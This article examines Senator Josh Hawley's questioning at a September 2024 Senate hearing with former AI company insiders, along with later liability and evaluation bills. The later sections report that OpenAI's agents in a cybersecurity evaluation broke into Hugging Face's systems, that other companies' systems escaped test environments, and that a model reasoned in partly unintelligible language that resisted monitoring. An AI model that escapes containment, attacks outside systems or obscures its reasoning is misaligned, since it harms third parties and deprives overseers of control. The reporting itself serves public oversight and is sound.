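# Josh Hawley at the September 2024 Senate hearing with AI company insiders

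## The hearing and what Hawley did in it

On 17 September 2024, a US Senate subcommittee heard sworn testimony from four people who had worked inside AI companies or sat on the board of one. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was the subcommittee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. He gave a short opening statement, asked questions in one five-minute round, and called on colleagues to speak while the chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, went to vote. Hawley put all four of his questions to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Three were about OpenAI's safety work and the fourth was about China. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), which the news site Tech Policy Press published the next day, contains no question from Hawley to the other witnesses, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris. The questions about protecting whistleblowers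 and whether companies reward staff for safety work came from Blumenthal.

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law is part of the Senate Judiciary Committee and deals with legal questions about technology and social media. According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, this was its sixth hearing on AI in that two-year Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified at the first, in May 2023. The official page, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), gives a 2 p.m. start in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building, with Blumenthal presiding. After the two senators' opening statements the witnesses took the oath, delivered prepared remarks and answered questions. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended, lists the same seven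 questioners as the transcript. They spoke in this order:

| Senator | Subjects | Who answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blumenthal | Shrinking safety teams; Toner's remark that internal guardrails are fragile | Harris, Toner |
| Hawley | OpenAI's safety work; China | Toner |
| Durbin | Whether government has the expertise to regulate AI | Mitchell, Harris |
| Kennedy | Telling consumers they are dealing with AI; licensing; liability | Harris, Toner |
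| Klobuchar | Payment for journalism; faked election material | Mitchell, Harris |
| Padilla | Government testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models; training data | Toner, Mitchell |
| Blumenthal | Resignations from OpenAI | Saunders, Mitchell |
| Blackburn | Meta's use of people's posts as training data; AI that acts by itself | Toner, Harris |
| Blumenthal | Whistleblowers; staff rewards; elections; child abuse images; openly released models; innovation and China; how soon human-level AI might come | All four |

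Hawley chaired the hearing for a time, and the transcript records two lines from him in that role, calling on Klobuchar and Padilla by name. China came up twice. Hawley raised it only with Toner, and near the end Blumenthal asked the whole panel a broader question about innovation and foreign competition.

### The witnesses

Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group that she helped to found in 2019. From 2021 until November 2023, she sat on the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI. She left after the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) spoke for herself and not for any organisation.

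Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, on the team later known as Superalignment, which looked for ways to help people understand and control AI systems. He resigned in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he explained that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions by itself about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI about as capable as a human at most work.

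Mitchell had been a researcher at Microsoft and, from 2016, at Google. According to her *Written Testimony* (Mitchell, 2024), she started a team on AI ethics at Google and helped introduce model cards, documents that describe a model's purpose and how well it works for different groups of people. Google dismissed her in February 2021. By 2024 she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for download, but she testified in a personal capacity.

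Harris worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, on election integrity and responsible AI teams that no longer exist. He then taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and advised a California policy group. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) mentioned two state bills on election deepfakes that he had helped draft and that were awaiting the governor's signature.

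Blumenthal told the panel that all four witnesses had left their companies over concerns about commitment to safety. That describes Saunders well but the others less well. Mitchell did not choose to leave Google, and in his statement Harris gave no reason for leaving Meta. In *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2024) attributed Toner's loss of her seat to Altman's manoeuvres. He also placed Toner and Saunders nearer to AI safety, which deals with the risk of people losing control of very capable systems, and Mitchell and Harris nearer to AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias and deepfakes. The two camps often quarrel, and he was pleased to see them agree on regulation and whistleblower protection.

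### The framework

Hawley and Blumenthal already had a plan for an AI law, a short five-part framework from September 2023. The outline published by Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. To get a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before release, control their data and report harmful incidents. The body could also audit them.

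The liability section would let both the oversight body and injured people sue companies when AI systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other recognised harms. It would also make clear that AI companies are not protected by Section 230, the law that exempts online platforms from most claims over what their users post. The remaining sections called for limits on exports of advanced AI to China, Russia and other adversaries, disclosure of what models are trained on and how safe they are, and protection of consumers and children. The framework contained nothing on whistleblowers, although Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked Congress to protect them.

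Three of the witnesses backed the framework or parts of it. Harris gave the strongest support. He thought it already held many of the answers, above all liability and a requirement to embed hard-to-remove marks of origin in AI-generated content. Saunders called an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency important steps. Toner commended the two senators' work on the framework, but her own proposals were lighter. She suggested a federal authority to license the auditors who inspect developers, whereas the framework would license the developers themselves. Mitchell asked for research funding and documentation rules and did not mention the framework during the hearing.

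They were endorsing a set of principles, because the senators had not yet published a bill. *Oversight of A.I* (2025), from the Senate Judiciary Committee, records a hearing on 12 September 2023 at which Blumenthal hoped to achieve legislation by the end of that year. A year later he told Senator Durbin that he hoped the text would be available "very, very shortly", and added that he would not hold Durbin to supporting a bill, since the text mattered. The copy of *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) that AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, collected the day after the hearing still has only the outline. The outline leaves open much that a bill would have had to settle, such as which models count as sophisticated and whether an injured person must prove that the developer was careless.

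Hawley had, however, put his name to narrower AI bills that did have text. Harris listed several, including a June 2023 bill with Blumenthal to remove Section 230 immunity for generative AI, and one with Klobuchar and others against deceptive AI in elections. In September 2025 Hawley returned to general-purpose systems with a bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Nextgov covered the bill in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

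### Hawley's argument for listening to insiders

Hawley began his opening statement by saying that he had little to add to Blumenthal's. He then gave a reason for taking this panel seriously, which comes to this:

1. The executives who had testified to the subcommittee had a large financial interest in what they were saying.
2. Those executives predicted that AI would be wonderful for the country, for its workers and for ordinary Americans.
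3. The day's witnesses had seen the technology from inside the companies and had less of a stake in painting a rosy picture.
4. So their testimony would start to test the executives' promises.

He had made part of this case a year earlier to executives from Microsoft and Nvidia. He told them he had no doubt that AI would benefit their companies, and that the test was whether it would benefit the American people.

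The executives' financial stake is hard to dispute, but their predictions were not all rosy. Blumenthal had just reminded the room that Altman told the subcommittee he feared AI could do significant harm, and Harris attached to his statement a list of ten chief executives under the heading of calls for regulation. Harris did not take those calls at face value because, in his experience, company leaders ask for regulation in general while their lobbyists weaken each particular bill, often by changing "shall" to "may". If he is right, executives can have a financial interest even when their public statements are gloomy, and a senator who looks for it only in cheerful statements will miss some of it.

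Hawley spoke of promises to workers, but the witnesses' first-hand knowledge was of release decisions, security, training data and the standing of safety teams. Saunders said that AGI would radically change employment, and Mitchell told Klobuchar that she knew many journalists who had lost their jobs, but neither claim rested on what they had seen inside OpenAI or Google. The promise they could test was that the companies were being careful, and Hawley's first three questions to Toner were about that.

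Hawley's claim that the witnesses had less at stake needs the most qualification. Former staff who agree to testify are a self-selected group, and the panel included no one who had stayed at these companies or left them content. Some of the four had grounds for a grievance, since Toner had lost a board seat in a fight with Altman and Google had dismissed Mitchell. Some were also campaigning for regulation. Fortune (2024) reported that a few weeks before the hearing Saunders had co-written a letter about SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. The letter said that OpenAI's objections to the bill "do not seem in good faith". Harris wrote that his priority since leaving Meta had been the passage of binding AI regulation. The witnesses therefore had a stake in persuading senators to regulate, but none of this gave them a financial reason to praise AI, so it is still defensible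 to say, as Hawley cautiously did, that they did not have "quite the vested interest".

The witnesses' inside knowledge could also have been out of date. When they testified, Saunders had been gone from OpenAI for seven months, Toner for ten, and Mitchell had been gone from Google for three and a half years. Toner relied on what others had reported about events at OpenAI after her departure.

Blumenthal asked what companies should do about images of child sexual abuse in the data used to train AI. Harris brought up Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose training data included such images, according to researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory. He said the company Runway had removed its copy from Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, a few weeks earlier, perhaps because he had contacted the companies about it. But he said Hugging Face had chosen not to take down other versions,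 and users had uploaded dozens more. Harris said that he respected Mitchell's research and did not expect her to answer for her employer. She replied that she had not been aware of this and wanted to follow up. She added that trying to identify such images probably breaks several laws, which makes the problem hard to investigate.

Harris's criticism had some independent support. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2023) had reported that the Stanford researchers wanted platforms to stop offering versions of the older model for download, and that their report also addressed Hugging Face by name. The AI Incident Database's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) gives more detail about the hosting, but it reproduces a magazine article that Harris co-wrote, so it is not independent support. Mitchell was a former insider at one AI company and a paid employee of another,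 and an outside critic knew something important about her current employer that she did not. This does not undermine what she said about Google, but it means that listeners have to consider what each witness knew about each subject and whom they worked for.

A defender of Hawley's argument can answer that motive matters less when a claim is sworn and specific enough to check. Saunders testified that for long periods OpenAI had security holes that would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Access records and other engineers' recollections could confirm or refute that, whatever Saunders felt about the company. His estimate of at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years can't be checked in the same way, and his oath is evidence only that he believed it. Checkable testimony seems the best case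 for hearing from insiders, but somebody has to check it. No one from OpenAI was on the panel to respond, and no senator, Hawley included, asked Saunders when the holes had existed or whether OpenAI had closed them.

### Limits of the record

Tech Policy Press labels its transcript "lightly edited", and it still contains errors. Hawley addresses "Mr. Toner", and Blumenthal refers to "San Altman". Some errors change the meaning. Saunders said in his written statement that OpenAI did not prioritise internal security, then began a new sentence about the holes that existed when he was there. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) attached "when I was at OpenAI" to the first sentence, which narrows a general criticism to his own years at the company. The written statements settle such doubts about the witnesses' prepared remarks, but checking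 Hawley's questions or Toner's answers requires comparing the transcript with the video.

The committee's page for the hearing lists the four written statements but no answers to written follow-up questions, which senators often send after a hearing. The print of the September 2023 hearing includes such answers, as does the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025), the page for a September 2025 hearing on Meta's research into child safety. The 2024 page therefore gives no sign that Hawley sent written questions to Saunders, Mitchell or Harris, but it is weak evidence that he did not, since the official print of the 2023 hearing did not appear until 2025.

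## Hawley's questions about OpenAI's safety work

Hawley said he wanted to pick up from an answer Toner had just given Blumenthal. Blumenthal had asked her to explain her written statement that her time on OpenAI's board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Toner gave two examples. She said Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI–Microsoft body meant to approve releases of OpenAI's models. She also said that after she left OpenAI's board, the company launched GPT-4o, the model behind its new voice assistant, the day before a Google event, and people inside the company raised concerns that it had been unable to keep all its safety commitments before the launch.

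### What Altman told the board

Hawley began by quoting Toner's statement from earlier in 2024 that Altman had misinformed the board about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. He asked her to elaborate, explaining that he wanted to know what OpenAI was actually doing for safety, partly because of what Altman had told the subcommittee.

Toner answered as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. She said one process she had in mind was the deployment safety board, and mentioned Microsoft's breach again. She also discussed the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding whether to release them. She thought the framework was a good idea, but said people had raised concerns about how well OpenAI could comply with it. She added that OpenAI had moved the respected expert who ran the preparedness team to another role, and she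 worried about how much influence the team would still have.

Nearly all of this is about the processes rather than what Altman told the directors. Toner did not identify any inaccurate statement, and Hawley did not ask again. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, has the kind of detail Hawley wanted. In that account, which draws on insiders, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the board about the test in India. The committee's records could show how many enhancements it had approved, but not whether Altman misled the board deliberately or made a mistake.

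OpenAI describes the dispute differently. After Altman's return, the company's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that the earlier directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. When Toner spoke about the inaccurate information in a podcast interview that May, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter, and he repeated the finding on safety.

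The review and Toner's claim are compatible, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive who misinforms them about safety approvals even if they don't think any particular product is unsafe. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot tell what the lawyers thought of the three enhancements.

### Altman's assurances to the Senate

Hawley then read out two passages from Altman's May 2023 testimony and asked Toner whether they were accurate in her experience. The wording matches Altman's opening statement in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official print of the hearing. Altman said OpenAI made significant efforts to build safety into its systems at all levels. He also said that before releasing any new system, the company tested it extensively, engaged external experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits", improved the model's behaviour and put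 monitoring in place.

Hawley stopped just before Altman's most specific claim. Altman went on to say that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, with tests for dangerous capabilities and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave.

Toner replied, "I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way." She said the real questions were how much is enough, who decides, and what incentives drive the decisions. After a company states a commitment, carrying it out takes many small decisions about who gets which information and who is in the room. A safety team may help shape a product from the start, or it may receive the product a couple of weeks before launch with instructions to make it as good as it can. Toner added that she was not describing specific incidents at OpenAI, and that people at several companies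 had told her they wanted outside guardrails to help them slow down.

This was a substantial concession. Hawley had given her an opening to say under oath that Altman had misled the Senate, and she did not take it. Her criticism makes more sense once four claims are pulled apart:

- **A safety process exists.** Toner accepted this and named two.
- **The company follows it.** She doubted this in her first answer, citing India and the concerns about the Preparedness Framework.
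- **The process is sufficient**, so that a model which passes is safe enough to release. Altman's statement contains no standard for this. Two weeks of testing and six months of testing could both count as "extensive".
- **The right people judge sufficiency.** Altman mentioned independent audits but did not explain who chooses the auditors, what they may see, or whether a bad result would stop a release.

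Altman said that OpenAI had a process and, with the words "any new system", implied that it used the process regularly. Hawley asked whether this was true. Toner could mostly agree that it was, because her main objections were about whether the process was sufficient and who judged that, and Altman had promised very little on either point.

### The test in India

The India episode is relevant to whether the companies followed their existing review process. Microsoft wrote in an account of its safety policies that it and OpenAI had set up the joint board's processes in 2021. It said they had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment, and had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

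Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the allegation publicly in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald carried in June 2024. He said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. The board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users and, by his account, did nothing to stop a wider release.

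Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft reportedly later confirmed that the tests had used GPT-4.

Some observers found the allegation thin. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that it rested on what some employees believed. It added that confidentiality agreements might explain why he and his colleagues said so little. Toner's testimony strengthens the allegation because she was under oath and had been an OpenAI director at the time. However, she described the episode to Blumenthal as already publicly reported, so it is unclear how much she knew first-hand.

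If Toner and Kokotajlo are right, a process existed and Microsoft did not follow it. Microsoft could still truthfully say that GPT-4 went through the joint review, since the review may have come after the test. Altman's 2023 assurance also holds if read narrowly, because it was about what OpenAI does before a release, and Microsoft ran the test. But people in India who used GPT-4 in 2022 were probably using a model that OpenAI had not finished testing, since OpenAI released it in March 2023 after more than six months of evaluations.

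Kokotajlo's claim about what happened afterwards is more serious than the missing approval. Toner placed the breach in the early days of the process, so the two companies could plausibly have misunderstood a new rule. But a safety board that learns of a breach and lets the release go ahead has little authority, however good its procedures are. If Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors, as Hagey's sources say, nobody above the safety board had a chance to step in.

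### Whether OpenAI was doing enough

Hawley's third and broadest question was whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. Toner said that this depended entirely on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were correct. She was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong, as they might well be, but did not say that OpenAI was doing enough in either case.

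In her written statement, Toner explained why the answer depends on speed. She wrote that the science of measuring AI's abilities and risks was extremely immature, and that even companies trying hard to do the right thing had no clear idea what testing was sufficient for their newest model. She called existing safety methods, such as training chatbots not to say certain things, "bandaids" that were unlikely to hold as systems became smarter. On this view, a testing process that is good enough for one model can be inadequate for its successor, and the faster models improve, the sooner that happens.

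Hawley had asked about OpenAI's products and the public, but her answer did not cover harms from AI already in use, such as the faked election material that senators raised that afternoon. Those harms do not depend on anyone's forecast. Mitchell or Harris might have given him a less conditional answer about them, but he did not ask either witness.

In September 2024 nobody knew which of Toner's two cases was real. She wrote that many people at the leading companies expected human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. As an example of how quickly AI was advancing, Saunders says in the Hendrix transcript that o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing, won a gold medal on problems from an international computer science competition that its predecessor would not have qualified for.

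Better measurements now exist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models were reaching up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If the doubling rate held for a year, time horizons would grow about tenfold, and an unchanged safety process would face very different models by the end of that year.

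Progress has been fast enough that Toner's "serious concerns" now seem the more relevant half of her answer, but these figures do not show that the most aggressive predictions were right. Software tasks with checkable answers are only part of human work, completing a task half the time is well short of doing a job reliably, and the three-year forecast runs until September 2027. Applying Toner's concerns to OpenAI today would also require knowing how much its safety work has improved since she left.

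### Who judges what is enough

Fortune (2024) reported that Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, had argued in the Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. In her statement to the Senate, Toner asked Congress to require audits of some AI systems. Without independent audits, she wrote, lawmakers have to rely on what companies tell them. She saw auditors as a middle way between secrecy and full disclosure, because a company can show confidential material to a vetted auditor without publishing it.

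Altman had said something similar at the 2023 hearing, when Blumenthal asked him about independent testing laboratories that would publish scorecards for AI models. Altman called this a great idea and said that independent audits were very important. He also suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. So Altman and Toner agreed in principle that a company should not be the only judge of its own models, but it was difficult to turn that principle into an obligation.

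Hawley and Blumenthal tried to do so in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. As introduced, the bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, which could include a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

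The bill would change who examines a model, but it does less to define what counts as sufficient. A developer complies by taking part and supplying information, and the bill sets no score that a model must reach before release. It would leave that standard to the later plan, which may be sensible given how immature Toner thought the science was. Until then, a company could cooperate fully, receive a worrying result and still release the model. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and it had not become law by the autumn of 2026. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that in late September the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm was still telling senators that the country needed new laws.

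Outside groups already judge AI companies' safety claims to a limited extent, without a law requiring it. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, claimed that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims their developers did not intend. In October METR published a review of that claim. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

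METR's review is much closer to the answer Hawley wanted about OpenAI than anything he got in 2024. METR could accept a company's conclusion while rejecting much of the reasoning behind it, and it learned something from the withheld examples that readers of the public report could not. But its verdict has the same weakness as Toner's, since a risk that is low because models are limited may rise as they improve. The review also concerns Anthropic, so it is not evidence about OpenAI's safety work.

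### Hawley's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she testified. By then Hawley chaired a different subcommittee, the Senate Homeland Security panel on disaster management, and this time he put his questions directly to Altman.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of Hawley's letter, he asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and requested documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies. The letter, dated 9 September, was partly a response to OpenAI's report on the breach. Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew what the agents were doing, and he complained that the company had redacted many important details. He also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said publicly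 that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigate the breach, but Axios described their investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley accused OpenAI of leaving the investigators with "limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". His complaint concerns a point Altman left vague in 2023, when he told senators that OpenAI brought in outside experts but did not say how much it would let them see.

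*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans, who called the incident an important moment for AI safety and a warning about more capable AI. He said that OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report on what it had learned and how it was strengthening its security. According to Axios, OpenAI also slowed the release of its own model after the breach. On the day ABC News reported Hawley's investigation, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models themselves.

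Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. Liu reported that Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. The witnesses included Kokotajlo and the heads of two organisations that test AI models, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. The panel's senior Democrat, Andy Kim, worried that policymakers did not know how many such incidents had occurred, because companies might never report many of them.

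Hobbhahn asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development, not only before release. He also wanted developers to keep a model's reasoning readable to people. Evaluators use that reasoning to work out what the model is trying to do. He said researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in language that was partly unintelligible to humans, and that they had no reliable way to monitor such a model.

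## Commercial pressure, liability and the China argument

Toner told Hawley that company leaders have to trade off safety work against shipping products, making profits and attracting investors. Hawley did not ask her how those pressures work in practice. Most of the detail on that comes from answers to Blumenthal, who asked near the end of the hearing whether companies reward staff for better safety features or for racing to market.

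### How the pressure works

Saunders said that OpenAI often told customers it would ship a product by a certain date before deciding how much safety work to do, a decision subject to "office politics". Toner wrote that launch dates "in some companies" dictate how much safety work staff can fit in beforehand, and she asked senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. Saunders was describing his own employer, though he named no particular launch. Toner was describing several unnamed companies, based partly on what people in the industry had told her.

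The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 fits their description, though both had left OpenAI by then. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which three people familiar with the matter said safety staff felt pressure to rush a new test for catastrophic risks to meet leadership's deadline. The testing took a week, and OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before it began. An OpenAI representative said in the Sun Journal that he had realised time would be tight, but that he and company leaders had agreed in April on a "fallback plan" that depended on the test results. He also said the preparedness team had top executives' full support.

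Saunders also said OpenAI was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow researchers down or make extra work for them, because it had an internal goal called "maintaining research velocity". His account is first-hand, and it may explain the security holes he had testified about earlier. Closing them would have taken researchers time every week to prevent a theft that might never happen.

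Harris and Mitchell explained why employees have little reason to resist commercial pressure. Harris said an acquaintance at Facebook avoided safety teams like his because nobody can list a disaster they prevented on a performance review. He had also heard of people having to show that their work reduced the number of public relations emergencies. These stories are hearsay, although Harris heard similar ones throughout his five years on such teams. Neither witness had promotion figures, but Mitchell said that people who focus on safety and ethics are promoted more slowly than their peers, so fewer of them become the leaders who set a company's norms.

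Mitchell's most direct evidence is how she responded to the problem at Google. In Hendrix's transcript, she says incentives there pushed developers to launch products quickly. She says she decided ethical practices would do better if she could turn them into launches, which led to model cards.

Harris had earlier told Blumenthal about a metaphor that he said was used at two or more of the biggest technology companies. Regulators are a bear chasing the companies, and the bear eats the slowest one. A company therefore only needs to point to a competitor whose safety work is worse, and any further spending on safety is wasted. Harris did not name the companies or say who had told him the story, so it is weak evidence of what any company intended. But if companies do behave this way, they can all cut safety staff together without any of them attracting more attention from regulators. Harris said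 that trust and safety teams had shrunk dramatically across the industry. The only exception he had noticed was TikTok, which had hired many of the people other companies let go. That fits the metaphor well, because Congress had just passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

Competition can also undo a company's voluntary restraint. Harris said that Facebook reduced viral videos in 2018, that TikTok filled the gap, and that Facebook and Instagram were now using similar videos to win back market share. He worked at Facebook at the time, but TikTok's rise had other causes.

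### The warnings inside OpenAI

Two years after the hearing, the New York Times found emails that show this kind of trade-off. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of the Times story, describes emails in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Some months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

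Times reporters saw the emails, which makes this better evidence than most of the 2024 testimony on incentives. But the emails do not show that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have stopped the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that when OpenAI later tested its new monitors on a replay of the breach, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI knew by then what to look for, so the test somewhat overstates how well the monitors would have done. Still, 30 hours would have given staff plenty of time to step in.

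*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts at once when outside researchers report flaws. Some of those researchers had told the Times that OpenAI initially disregarded them. Pusateri acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. In October, twenty House Democrats complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the employees' warnings when it answered an earlier letter about its security.

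杨 also notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their systems got out of test environments and attacked other computers. One would expect such cases if Saunders was right that the pressure to deploy quickly affects the whole industry, but also if such agents are hard to contain however long a company takes.

### Liability as a remedy

A company bears the financial cost of delaying a release, while other people bear much of the harm from rushing it. Legal liability makes the company pay for some of the harm its product or conduct causes.

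In an invented example, a company can either ship a model now, with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to other people, or spend $3 million to delay the release for more testing, which cuts the chance to 0.5%.

| | Ship now | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the delay | $0 | $3 million |
| Expected harm to others | $10 million | $5 million |
| Total | $10 million | $8 million |

A company that has to pay for the harm compares the totals and delays the release. If it pays for none of the harm, it considers only the first row and ships, even though delaying would cost $3 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm.

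In this example, a delay is worthwhile for the company only if it expects to pay for more than 60% of the harm. If injured people could prove only half the time that the model caused their losses, the delay would save the company $2.5 million, so it would ship without delay. A company worth $500 million can't lose more than that, however great the harm, so the delay would again save it only $2.5 million. The catastrophes that Saunders feared, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, could cost more than any company owns.

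The example also uses probabilities that real companies don't have, which is the measurement problem Toner described. Liability would give companies a reason to estimate the risk, but a company could still badly underestimate it and release the product.

John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican, pressed the question of liability at the hearing, asking why existing tort and contract law were not adequate. Toner said it was very unclear how the different companies involved in building and supplying an AI system should share responsibility. The usual comparison was with software security, where she understood that many experts thought liability had worked poorly. She later gave Blumenthal a more encouraging precedent, in which banks developed better card security after rule changes made them pay for credit card fraud. Card fraud is an unusually favourable case for liability, though, because the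 losses are frequent, fairly easy to trace and well within a bank's means.

### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley had backed liability in the 2023 framework, and in September 2025 he and Durbin introduced a bill devoted to it. Their reasoning resembles the witnesses' testimony. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, blames AI companies for putting speed to market ahead of safe design. In the announcement, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin said letting victims sue would force companies to develop products with safety in mind.

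Under U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), people could sue a developer in federal court if its AI system harmed them and they could prove any of the following:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to a specific promise that the developer had made about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if people were misusing it in a foreseeable way.

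The developer would be strictly liable on the last ground, so it would have to pay even if it had taken all possible care. Harm would include financial loss and mental anguish as well as physical injury. State attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue.

Under the third ground, a developer that promised a particular test and skipped it might have to pay for any resulting harm. But a promise of "extensive testing", like the one Altman made to the Senate, would be hard to break, so companies would have a reason to keep their promises vague.

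The bill partly addresses both obstacles in the example. A court could sometimes infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred, without evidence of exactly what went wrong. For a design claim, however, the injured person would normally have to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable, safer alternative, which is hard for someone who has never seen inside the model. If the developer were insolvent or out of the court's reach, the business that deployed the system might have to pay instead. That would help with ordinary injuries but not with a disaster too large for either company to pay for, and the bill does not require insurance.

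The bill is also poorly suited to accidents like the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. Its provisions on defective design and strict liability refer to the system "at the time of sale or distribution", but a developer may not yet have sold or distributed a model that escapes from an internal evaluation. The victim might have a stronger claim under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflicted.

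Hawley returned to liability at his September 2026 hearing on that breach. Liu reported that he asked why the law should not simply apply a standard doctrine, "if you break it, you pay for it." Read literally, this goes further than his bill, which also requires the injured person to show carelessness, a broken promise or a defect. Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, said existing negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws might already cover some cases, but he expected a lot of confusing case law. He urged senators to consider strict liability where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, a narrower set of harms than the bill covers. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI over the breach under California's computer-access law. It sought an order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not damages. OpenAI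 called the suit "completely without merit".

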